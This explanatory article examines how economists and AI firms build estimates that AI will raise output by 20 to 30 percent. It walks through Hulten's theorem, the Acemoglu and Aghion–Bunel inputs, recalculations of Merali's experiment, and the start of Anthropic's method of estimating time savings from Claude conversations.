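# Estimates that AI automation of digital work will raise output by 20 to 30 percent: how they are built and what supports them

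## What a 20 to 30 percent gain in output means

Since 2023, economists, banks and AI companies have published estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic output. They range from AI adding less than 1 percent to US productivity over ten years to the US economy growing more than tenfold once AI can do everything that people now do at a computer. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

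Several calculations fall between those ends, at 20 to 30 percent. They mostly concern digital work, meaning work that a person can do entirely on a computer, and most of them cover the United States. They measure different quantities over different periods, and some are not forecasts, so their similar figures are not independent confirmations of a single finding.

### Output, productivity and the labour share

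In this literature, "output" nearly always means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GDP excludes most of what people do for themselves at home. Someone who plans a family holiday with a chatbot may save an evening, but this hardly changes GDP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, assigns no value to such household use.

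Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker. GDP is labour productivity times the amount of work, so a 20 percent gain in output per hour raises GDP by 20 percent only if total hours stay the same. If total hours fell by 5 percent because some displaced workers never found new jobs, GDP would rise by 14 percent.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, capital being the machines, buildings and computers that people work with. Suppose an insurer gives its clerks faster computers and each clerk then handles more claims. Labour productivity has gone up, but part of the increase is simply the return on the computers. TFP growth is what remains after subtracting that part. To do the subtraction, economists weight each input by its share of national income. In the United States the labour share, the part that goes to workers, is about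 60 percent, and the owners of capital receive the other 40. Hence:

growth in labour productivity = TFP growth + 0.4 × growth in capital per worker

Korinek and colleagues' baseline economy, which has no AI, fits this equation. TFP grows by 1 percent a year and capital per worker by 1.67 percent, so output per worker grows by 1 + 0.4 × 1.67 = 1.67 percent. The labour force grows by 0.33 percent a year, which brings GDP growth to 2 percent.

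The same technical advance raises labour productivity more than TFP because of that second term, which economists call capital deepening. Anthropic calculated in 2025, from records of how people use its Claude models, that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, but only 1.1 points to TFP growth. Over the decade, that compounds to about 20 percent for labour productivity and about 11 percent for TFP. Capital deepening also enlarges the low estimates. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, puts the ten-year TFP gain at no more than 0.71 percent, as quoted in a compilation of estimates in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Acemoglu's figure for GDP is 1.1 to 1.6 percent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

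### A higher level or a faster rate

An output uplift measures how much larger an economy is with AI than it would have been at the same date without it. The economy's course without AI is called the no-AI path. An economy of size 100 that grows by 2 percent a year without AI reaches 122 after ten years. With an uplift of 20 percent it reaches 146, and with 30 percent it reaches 158. Even if growth then drops back to 2 percent a year, the economy stays permanently larger than it would have been on the no-AI path.

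Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a small example of such a lasting step up. AI's contribution to annual US growth is projected to peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Once adoption saturates, growth stays 0.04 points above trend because of shifts between industries. GDP is 1.5 percent higher in 2035 than it would be without AI, and 3.7 percent higher in 2075.

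Growth of 30 percent a year is a much stronger claim than a one-off gain of 30 percent. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) built *GATE*, a model for the research group Epoch AI that simulates AI development and the economy together. Cunningham reports that with its default settings, world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035. Ten years at that pace would multiply output almost fourteenfold. In *Machines of Mind* (2023), Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combine a one-off gain of 18 percent over ten years with a permanent extra percentage point of annual growth. Cunningham reports that output then nearly doubles in twenty years, whereas productivity rises by 33 percent in their baseline.

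Converting a level into a rate takes one line:

extra growth per year = ln(1 + uplift) ÷ number of years

Raising output by 20 percent over ten years takes about 1.8 extra percentage points of growth a year, and raising it by 30 percent takes about 2.6. These figures are the natural logarithms of 1.2 and 1.3 divided by ten. (With annual compounding on a 2 percent trend, the economy has to grow by 3.9 or 4.7 percent a year, slightly more than the trend plus the extra points.) According to Anthropic, US labour productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since 1947 and by 1.8 percent since 2019, so a 20 percent uplift within a decade means roughly doubling productivity growth for ten years. The last ten-year period in which US GDP grew faster than 3.5 percent a year was 1992 to 2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists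 and other experts.

How much a gain in output raises annual growth depends on both its size and how long it takes. Over four years, a 20 percent gain requires an average of 4.6 extra percentage points of growth a year, and a 30 percent gain requires 6.6. Over twenty-five years, the same gains require only 0.7 and 1.0 points. Actual growth can be very uneven around these averages. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US GDP is 32 percent above the no-AI path by 2030, but almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, and by 2030 the economy is growing by 15 percent a year.

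*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, assumes that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which compounds to 16 percent. In the paper's model, as quoted by Cunningham, GDP ends up almost 30 percent higher. Nearly half of that gain must therefore come from elsewhere in the model, presumably from the extra investment that higher productivity attracts and from the links between industries.

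### Digital work, tasks, automation and augmentation

No official statistic counts digital work, so each author approximates it differently. Epoch AI's essay on automating remote work uses the narrowest definition: work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. The essay used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and 34 percent were labeled remote. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman counted whole jobs and found that 37 percent of them, accounting for 46 percent of US wages, could be done from home. Fewer occupations qualify when judged by their tasks, with only about 13 percent having remote work in all five of their most important tasks.

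"Cognitive work" is a broader category. For Korinek and colleagues it covers management, professional, sales and office occupations, but not construction workers or electricians. Surgeons and shop assistants both count as cognitive workers, though neither can do the job from home. In the model, AI can affect only some of the tasks in these occupations. Baily and his co-authors put cognitive work at about 60 percent of the economy, measured by wages. "Knowledge work" has no fixed boundary and usually means skilled office work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested consultants, data analysts and managers. Final estimates can differ greatly depending on whether they cover a third of tasks or three fifths of the economy, even if they make the same assumptions about how good AI is.

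Most of these calculations use the task as their unit, meaning a type of work such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. A job consists of many tasks, and AI seldom takes over all of them at once. Automation means that AI reviews the contract without a lawyer, while augmentation means that it helps a lawyer review more contracts in a day. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the gain in TFP is, to a first approximation, the same either way, provided the cost of a review falls by the same amount. But automation moves the pay for the task from workers to the owners of capital, even when the saving is small.

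### The published estimates

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field and found that most predictions have AI adding between 0.1 and about 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an OECD paper, is in the upper part of that range, at 0.4 to 0.9 points. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) estimates 0.8 to 1.3 points by analogy with earlier technologies. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated just under 1.5 points for the United States and a 7 percent increase in world GDP.

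*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) cites another estimate for the world, a gain of up to 4 percent, from Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund. Entrepreneur India reported a World Trade Organization estimate of 12 to 13 percent by 2040. Elon Musk told G20 finance ministers in September 2026 that AI would probably enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent, according to Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026).

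In the table, a percentage after a yearly rate is that rate compounded over ten years, except for Goldman Sachs, which gave its own.

| Study | Year | Economy | Horizon | Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, in Cunningham | 2024 | United States | 10 years | TFP | at most 0.71% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | United States | 2035 | TFP and GDP | 1.5% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 2026 | United States | 2030 | GDP | 1.6% |
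| Cerutti and colleagues, in Ye and colleagues | 2025 | World | 10 years | GDP | up to 4% |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 2024 | United States | 10 years | Labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 points a year; 4–9% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Cunningham | 2023 | World | 10 years | GDP | 7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 2026 | United States | 2030 | GDP | 8.3% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Not specified | 10 years | Productivity | 0.8–1.3 points a year; 8–14% |
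| World Trade Organization, in Entrepreneur India | 2025 | World | 2040 | GDP | 12–13% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Cunningham | 2023 | United States | 10 years from wide adoption | Labour productivity | just under 1.5 points a year; 15% |
| Baily and co-authors, in Cunningham | 2023 | United States | 10 years | Productivity and output | 18% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | United States | 10 years | Labour productivity | 1.8 points a year; about 20% |
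| Merali | 2025 | United States | 10 years | Productivity | about 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid scenario | 2026 | United States | 2050 | GDP | 25% |
| Musk, in Bernama | 2026 | World | None given | GDP | 20–30% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 2024 | Model economy | 10 years | GDP | almost 30% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2026 | United States | 2030 | GDP | 32% |
| *GATE* | 2025 | World | 2035 | Growth rate of GDP | 30% a year |
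| Epoch AI | undated | United States | Once AI does all remote work | GDP | twofold to more than tenfold |

The estimates in the rows between 20 and 32 percent cover different periods and use different baselines, so they support one another less than their closeness suggests. Merali and Anthropic estimated the gain in US productivity after a decade, which works out to 1.8 extra percentage points of growth a year. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is for US GDP in 2030 and would require about 7 extra points a year from 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute figure is for US GDP in 2050 and would require about 1. That figure, 25 percent, compares two forecasts by the economists it surveyed, who expected growth of 3.5 percent a year if AI advances very fast and 2.5 percent on their general expectations. Since their general expectations already include some AI, the gap from a path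 with no AI would probably be larger.

Applying any of the US estimates to the whole world requires a separate justification. Most studies cover the United States and other advanced economies, as Kose and Stamm (2026) note in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects*. Compilations can obscure which countries an estimate covers. Ye and colleagues, for example, list Acemoglu's estimate as "Global", though he calculated it from the tasks of American workers.

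Nearly every figure from 18 percent up also depends on an explicit assumption. Baily and his co-authors asked what follows if AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. Merali extended a measured trend in AI models ten years ahead, and Anthropic assumed that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and called the result an exercise, not a prediction. Aldasoro and colleagues assumed the productivity gain. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave the rapid progress behind the 25 percent figure an average probability of 14 percent. Cunningham quotes *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not personally expect growth of 30 percent a year in the United States over the next decade.

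Most forecasts of the likely gain are lower than 20 to 30 percent. Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both put it below 2 percent over the next decade. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points counts from widespread adoption. When it forecasts by calendar year, it expects AI to add 0.4 points to US growth by 2034. The only plain forecast of 20 to 30 percent in the table is Musk's, which he called a "rough estimate".

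## The formula that turns task savings into national productivity

Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1 percent and some of the estimates near 20 percent come from the same short multiplication. Its justification is a theorem about how a productivity gain in one part of an economy affects the total.

### Hulten's theorem

A hypothetical economy has 100 workers on equal pay, with 20 handling insurance claims and 80 building houses. Labour is the only cost and prices equal costs, so claims handling makes up 20 percent of GDP. A new tool cuts the labour needed for each claim by 10 percent. Eighteen workers can now handle the claims that used to need 20, which frees two for other work. Whether those two build houses or handle extra claims, they add about two workers' worth of output, so the economy produces about 2 percent more with the same 100 people. The national gain is the cost cut (10 percent)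 times the activity's share of GDP (20 percent).

*Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (Hulten, 1978) proved this for any number of industries, assuming competitive markets and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Because industries buy from one another, Hulten weighted each industry's productivity gain by its sales divided by GDP. These weights can add up to more than one, because a gain in steelmaking also gives carmakers more steel.

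For a small change in a competitive economy, the theorem gives the same answer regardless of many details that one would expect to matter. *Macroeconomics as Explicitly Aggregated Microeconomics* (Baqaee, 2021) lists these details, which include how easily buyers can find substitutes and how quickly workers can change jobs.

Estimates for AI apply the theorem to tasks instead of industries. Nobody has a direct measure of how much of GDP will come from tasks done with AI, or of how much cheaper those tasks will become, so economists build each of the two numbers from two others:

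TFP gain = exposed share × diffusion share × task-level gain × labour share

The exposed share is the part of the economy's work that AI could do or speed up considerably. The diffusion share is the fraction of that work for which firms actually use AI. The two papers below estimate it based on where AI would be profitable. The task-level gain is the saving in labour costs. Multiplying this gain by the labour share gives the saving in total costs, since a firm that needs fewer hours of work still pays for its offices and computers.

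### Two sets of inputs

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, puts the exposed share at 20 percent and the diffusion share at 23 percent, so AI affects 4.6 percent of GDP within ten years. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on that work, which is 14.4 percent of total costs at a labour share of 53.5 percent. This raises TFP by 0.66 percent after ten years (0.046 × 0.144). An earlier version of the paper gave 0.71 percent because it used a labour share of 57 percent.

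Aghion and Bunel, whose estimate by analogy with electricity and computing appears in the table above, also ran Acemoglu's formula with their own inputs and got ten times his result. The MIT Stone Center, a research group on inequality and work, compares the two calculations in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that also lets readers enter their own values.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
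|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Diffusion share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Task-level gain | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies the inputs. Replacing Acemoglu's exposed share with theirs raises his result from 0.66 percent to 2.0 percent. Also using their diffusion share raises it to 4.3 percent, adopting their task-level gain raises it to 6.4 percent, and adopting their labour share raises it to 6.8 percent.

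Acemoglu measured exposure with ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge how much of each of some 19,000 work tasks AI could affect. He counted a task as exposed only if the rating was above half, and weighted occupations by their wages. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which rates the abilities that work requires and finds about 60 percent of tasks in the United States exposed. Aghion and Bunel assume that the exposed share of GDP is similar. Their measure is broader than Acemoglu's and presumably includes more work that AI helps only a little, so one would expect a lower average gain, but they use a higher one than he does.

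Both diffusion shares come from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision (software that interprets images) and found that AI would be worth its cost in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied this figure to all AI for lack of another source, and says that doing so is "not an innocuous step". Aghion and Bunel object that the figure reflects current costs, so using it for the next decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. That assumption is hard to defend, though the right rate of decline is debatable. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year. At that rate, the share would reach about 50 percent in ten years. Acemoglu argues that the cost of a task falls more slowly than the cost of chips, because programming and data also cost money. If the cost of a task fell by 10 percent a year, which he considers aggressive, the share would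 be 30 percent and the TFP gain about 0.9 percent.

The task-level gains come from three trials. In one, office workers with ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40 percent faster. In another, programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished an assignment 55.8 percent faster. In the third, an AI tool raised the productivity of customer service staff by 14 percent. Acemoglu averaged the writing and customer service results because he thought the programming assignment too narrow to represent other work. Including it would raise his TFP estimate to 0.89 percent. Aghion and Bunel averaged all three, and used 25 percent rather than 14 for customer service because the gain grew to about that level within a few months. The writing and programming trials used GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-3, so neither average reflects what later models can do.

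Aghion and Bunel also calculated a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, using the lowest and highest values they found plausible for each input. Their central estimate of 0.68 points is near the middle, although it uses the highest task-level gain in their range and nearly the highest exposed share. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also used Acemoglu's framework, with a wider range of affected occupations, to get its estimate of 1.5 percent.

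### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu considers even 0.66 percent an upper bound. His main argument is that the trials tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. A task is easy if success is observable and depends in a simple way on what one does, as in boiling an egg or writing a standard piece of code. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because many conditions and past events could be responsible, and no large collection of cases records which diagnoses were right. An AI model therefore has to learn from what doctors usually do, and Acemoglu expects it to end up about as good as the average doctor, which would limit the savings.

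To quantify this, he and a research assistant sorted the exposed tasks by their wording, treating verbs such as "transcribe" and "classify" as signs of easy tasks and verbs such as "diagnose" and "advise" as signs of hard ones. Easy tasks made up about 73 percent of the exposed work, measured by wages. For the hard tasks, he assumed a labour saving of 7 percent, half the gain in the customer service trial. This assumption lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent.

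Acemoglu makes clear that the 7 percent is a guess, but the result barely depends on it. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the TFP gain would still be 0.48 percent. The same correction would lower Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent to about 5.4, so hard tasks explain little of the gap between the two papers.

Acemoglu's own example of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, weakens his distinction between easy and hard tasks. No simple rule links a protein's chemical sequence to its shape, but researchers can check the result, and with enough computing power AlphaFold outperformed people. Complexity alone evidently does not limit AI to the level of the average expert. Acemoglu's argument is strongest for work whose results nobody can check, which is probably only part of the work he classifies as hard.

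His other two reasons for caution, both about timing, are that fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019 and that reorganizing work around a new technology is slow and costly. The 2019 figure predates ChatGPT by three years, so it is a weak guide to adoption since then.

Some critics think Acemoglu's overall estimate is too low. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), called a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible, in contrast to the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu calculated. Cowen's figure is close to Aghion and Bunel's 0.68, but it is a judgement rather than a calculation.

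### Inputs that would give 20 percent

With a labour share of 57 percent, the product of the other three inputs must be 0.35 for TFP to rise by 20 percent. Raising GDP by 20 percent requires a smaller product, because higher productivity attracts investment. In Acemoglu's simplest version, the capital stock grows at the same rate as output, and the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by 0.57. The labour share then cancels out, so the GDP gain equals exposed share × diffusion share × task-level gain.

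The table shows the task-level gain that each target requires. The third row shows the gain required if AI is used for all the work in jobs that can be done from home, which account for 46 percent of US wages.

| Exposed share | Diffusion share | Gain needed for 20% more TFP | Gain needed for 20% more GDP | Gain needed for 30% more GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Acemoglu) | 23% | 763% | 435% | 652% |
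| 20% | 100% | 175% | 100% | 150% |
| 46% (work from home) | 100% | 76% | 43% | 65% |
| 60% (Aghion and Bunel) | 50% | 117% | 67% | 100% |
| 68% (highest in their range) | 80% | 64% | 37% | 55% |

For TFP, only two of the five rows require a task-level gain well below 100 percent, and in both, AI is used for about half of all work. The trials found average gains of 27 to 40 percent. With a gain of 40 percent, AI would have to be used for 88 percent of all work to raise TFP by 20 percent. Merali reaches about 20 percent much as the second row does, with an exposed share of 19.9 percent, a task-level gain of 175 percent and no deduction for incomplete use.

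The target for GDP is easier to reach. With the highest value in Aghion and Bunel's range for every input, the formula gives a TFP gain of 12.4 percent and a GDP gain of almost 22 percent. Their central inputs give a GDP gain of 12 percent. Both GDP figures assume that all the extra investment happens within the decade, but Acemoglu notes that it may take longer. He adds that the investment comes out of consumption, so people benefit by less than the rise in GDP.

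### Large changes

A task-level gain above 100 percent must be a gain in output per hour, because a cost saving cannot exceed 100 percent. If a worker finishes a task in half the time, the labour cost falls by 50 percent and output per hour rises by 100 percent. Strictly, Hulten's theorem uses a third measure, the change in the natural logarithm, which is 0.69 in this case. For gains of a few percent, the three measures are almost equal, so the choice hardly affects the result.

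When gains are large, the way the saving is measured matters a lot. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI cuts the cost of the work it does by 55 percent. That equals a 123 percent rise in output per unit of cost, or a logarithmic change of 0.8. With their other inputs, the formula gives a TFP gain of 10 percent using the cost cut, 22 percent using the rise in output per unit of cost, and 14 percent using the logarithm. They use the logarithm, and the result is close to the 13.4 percent from their full model.

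Even the formula with logarithms can overstate the gain if the economy cannot easily use more of what has become cheaper. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers handle insurance claims and 80 build houses, and people always want claims and houses in the same proportions. If the labour needed for each claim falls by 90 percent, 2 claims handlers and 80 builders can produce the old output, so 100 workers can produce 22 percent more. The formula with logarithms predicts 46 percent, and the version using the percentage rise in output per hour predicts 180 percent. Claims handling also falls from 20 percent of all costs to about 2 percent, so eliminating its remaining labour would add only another 2.5 percent to output.

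Hulten's formula keeps each activity's share fixed at its starting value, and Baqaee's work with Emmanuel Farhi shows that the formula's error depends on how much these shares change. Baqaee compares electricity generation with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of about 3 percent of US GDP, so the formula gives them equal weight, although losing electricity would do far more damage. In a model that Baqaee and Farhi fitted to the US economy, accounting for changes in shares almost tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. It also reduced the estimated benefits of positive shocks. For AI, this suggests that the formula overstates large gains when they are confined to part of the economy's work.

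Task-level gains can also overstate output gains within a single occupation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers and found that AI tools, up to and including autonomous coding agents, raised coding activity by 180 percent but the number of projects by only 50 percent and software releases by 30 percent. Using 180 percent as the task-level gain for all software work would overstate the increase in releases sixfold. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings and court dates.

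The theorem also assumes that no firm can charge much more than its costs. Baqaee and Farhi found that about half of the growth in US TFP from 1997 to 2014 came from resources moving between firms, mainly towards firms with high profit margins. AI could speed up or reverse such shifts, but the formula would not account for either change.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only work that people already do. It leaves out new products and new kinds of work, faster research, and improvements to tasks already automated before AI. Acemoglu excluded new tasks partly because they are hard to measure and partly because he thinks AI companies are more interested in automation and advertising than in creating such tasks. He left out AI's effect on science because he did not expect it to produce large advances within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,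 argues that these omissions are the paper's biggest problem, because the paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels.

The omissions could be large, judging by Acemoglu's estimates. In a rough illustration, he calculates that manipulative uses of AI, such as addictive social media and misleading advertising, might add 2 percent to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent. That GDP gain is larger than his estimate for all existing tasks. He also believes that AI could bring much larger benefits if companies designed it to give workers such as nurses and electricians reliable information. In October 2026, he called AI "potentially very important and transformative" in posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026).

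Aghion and Bunel think their estimate may be a lower bound, because AI that helps produce ideas could raise growth permanently instead of giving it a one-time boost. But they point out that new materials and drugs still need real-world testing, and that a few large companies' dominance of data and computing power could slow growth.

Another limitation is that the inputs describe AI at one moment. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a study of how automation contributed to past US growth, explains that when automation proceeds gradually, a firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same. The switch itself saves nothing, and the saving comes later, as the machine gets cheaper or better. A trial held soon after AI becomes good enough for a task would therefore miss most of the eventual gain.

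The formula also takes the number of workers as given, but if AI can replace workers, building more computers can expand output. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) shows that a textbook growth model that allows this can produce explosive growth. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it would require, among other things, fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on whatever AI makes cheap. They suggest 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. After ten years at that pace, the economy would be 21 to 34 percent larger than if it had grown 2 percent a year.

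## Estimates near 20 percent from an experiment and from chat records

Merali and Anthropic both used Hulten's theorem to reach their estimates of about 20 percent, but replaced the 27 percent labour saving in Acemoglu's calculation with their own, much larger gains. Merali measured how fast professionals worked with and without AI, then projected further improvement in the models. Anthropic had Claude estimate time savings from transcripts of its own conversations, and assumed AI would stay at its 2025 level.

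### An experiment with 500 professionals

Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 90 percent of applicants failed the screening for attention and professional competence. The tasks imitated ordinary office work and took about 26 minutes on average. In one task, a manager used two long documents from the International Monetary Fund to correct a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece, then emailed the analyst feedback. Other participants evaluated supplier contracts, ran statistical tests or made slides.

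Merali randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of thirteen language models of different sizes and ages. Everyone received $15 for acceptable work, and $30 if expert graders gave it at least 5 points out of 7. The main measure of speed is base pay per minute, which excludes the bonus. Since base pay is the same for everyone, a person who finishes in half the time earns twice as much per minute.

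AI raised base pay per minute by $0.56, which Merali reports as an 81 percent increase, and it raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. With bonuses included, pay per minute rose by 146 percent.

The gains came mostly from analysis and writing tasks, where base pay per minute rose by $0.83. It rose by only $0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, on tasks that required other software or several outside steps, such as drawing up a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But participants had little more than a chat window, so the experiment is poor evidence of what AI agents with full access to a computer can do on such tasks.

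Merali also compared the models by release date. Each year of model progress was associated with an 8 percent reduction in time per task. The reduction was about 11 percent a year for analysis and writing, and about 5 percent, again indistinguishable from zero, for tasks that needed tools.

However, participants with better models did not produce better work. They averaged about 4.35 points whichever model they used, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI. Graders gave answers that the best models wrote alone an average of more than 6 points, so participants using those models made the answers worse. A firm that used the best models' answers unchanged could gain more than Merali's figures for speed imply, at least on short, self-contained tasks like these.

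### From 81 percent to 20 percent

The calculation begins with workers who are 1.813 times as productive with AI as without it. Merali assumes that task times keep falling by 8 percent a year and uses the fifth year to represent the whole decade. By then, a task takes 0.92⁵, or 66 percent, of the time that it takes with current AI. Hence:

task-level gain = 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ − 1 = 175%

He takes the exposed share and the labour share from an early version of Acemoglu's paper:

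productivity gain = 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

A year earlier, Merali had used the same method to estimate an output gain of 6.9 percent. For that estimate, he ran an experiment with 300 professional translators, who worked 31 percent faster with AI. He used the differences between models to project what the two trials behind Acemoglu's 27 percent would find with the models expected in 2030, and got an average task-level gain of 61 percent. Both papers used the same exposed share and labour share, so the entire increase from 6.9 to 19.9 percent comes from raising the task-level gain from 61 to 175 percent.

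### Recalculating Merali's estimate

The recalculations below are not Merali's. Each row changes one choice and keeps the rest of his calculation.

| Choice changed | Task-level gain | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (published estimate) | 175% | 19.9% |
| AI used for 23% of exposed work | 175% | 4.6% |
| AI used for 50% of exposed work | 175% | 9.9% |
| Gain entered as a logarithm | 1.01 | 11.5% |
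| Gain entered as a cost cut | 64% | 7.2% |
| Year ten instead of year five | 317% | 36.0% |
| No further progress in AI | 81% | 9.2% |
| Starting gain of 50%, without statistical controls | 128% | 14.5% |
| Starting gain of 7%, from average task time | 62% | 7.0% |
| Starting gain of 146%, including bonuses | 273% | 31.0% |

Merali's most important choice is to drop Acemoglu's 23 percent diffusion share, which amounts to setting the share at 100 percent. He does this because language models cost very little to run. Running them for nearly 1,400 translation tasks cost less than a dollar in total, and he cites a report that the cost of a given level of performance was falling tenfold each year. He also notes that computer vision, the source of the 23 percent, can require cameras and other equipment.

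These reasons justify rejecting 23 percent, but they do not establish 100 percent. Firms also have to connect AI to their systems, train staff and check the results, and some will not have done so within ten years even where it would be profitable. Merali's estimate falls to 9.9 percent if the figure is 50 percent, as Aghion and Bunel assume.

Merali measures the gain from AI as the rise in output per hour, whereas Acemoglu uses the cost saving. Merali's 175 percent rise is equivalent to a 64 percent saving in labour. The theorem strictly requires the logarithm of the output ratio, which makes the gain 1.01 instead of 1.75 and lowers the estimate to 11.5 percent. There is little reason to use the percentage rise, except that experiments commonly report it.

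Merali calls his result a gain in GDP, but the formula gives the gain in TFP. If investment keeps pace with output, the labour share cancels out and the logarithm gives a GDP gain of 0.199 × 1.01, or 20 percent. The corrections for the logarithm and for investment offset each other almost exactly, so on Merali's other assumptions 20 percent is a defensible figure for GDP, but not for TFP.

Using the fifth year makes the estimate lower. The increase in output by the end of the decade depends on the gain in year ten, which is 317 percent on Merali's trend. Using that gain would raise his result to 36 percent, or to 16 percent with the logarithm. He describes the midpoint as a representative average. A better justification would be that firms adopt new models late, so in year ten many of them work about as fast as the best models allowed in year five.

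The starting gain of 81 percent is less certain than it looks. Merali divides the $0.56 gain by $0.69, which he describes as the average pay per minute without AI. But $0.69 is the constant in a regression that controls for profession and task, and such a constant normally represents pay for one particular task. The actual average without AI was $0.98. Without the controls, AI added $0.49 to that, or 50 percent.

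Average task time changed far less, falling from 26.7 to 25.0 minutes, a 6 percent drop that is not statistically significant. The two results are compatible because an average of pay per minute gives great weight to the fastest workers. For example, one person might take 10 minutes and another 40. If AI enables the faster one to finish in 5, their average pay per minute rises by 80 percent, but their total time falls by only 10 percent, from 50 minutes to 45. An employer who pays by the hour saves 10 percent. Total time is therefore the better measure for a forecast of national productivity, and it supports a much smaller starting gain. However, the experiment was too small to measure the change in total time well, and the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 20 percent.

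More than half of the 19.9 percent comes from the assumed progress of AI after the experiment. Merali estimated the 8 percent trend behind this assumption from all participants, treating those without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. The trend therefore includes part of the gain from having AI at all, which the 81 percent already covers, so compounding the two counts some of that gain twice.

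Among participants who had AI, he tested the effect of the computing power used to train the model. They took 6 percent less time per task when the model was trained with ten times as much computing power, but this result could easily be due to chance. Consultants were slower with the larger models, though that could also be chance. The translation experiment gives firmer support for a trend, because translators completed tasks about 12 percent faster for each tenfold increase, a statistically significant result.

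Some of Merali's choices make the estimate too low. The 81 percent is an average over old and new models, so the newest models probably helped more. He leaves out improvements in quality. He also holds the exposed share at 19.9 percent for ten years, although AI is likely to become useful for more kinds of work.

If the calculation combines the logarithm, the year-ten gain and AI use in half of the exposed work, TFP rises by 8 percent and GDP by 14 percent. These figures still rely on the 81 percent starting gain and the full 8 percent trend. Getting 20 percent from this experiment requires almost complete adoption or a much larger exposed share.

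### Time savings estimated from Claude conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, relies on ordinary use instead of an experiment, with a sample of 100,000 conversations from the chat website Claude.ai. Claude read each transcript and estimated how many hours a competent professional with the necessary background and tools would need for the work without AI. Since nobody timed the users, Claude also estimated how many minutes they had spent on the work with its help, including reading, thinking and reviewing.

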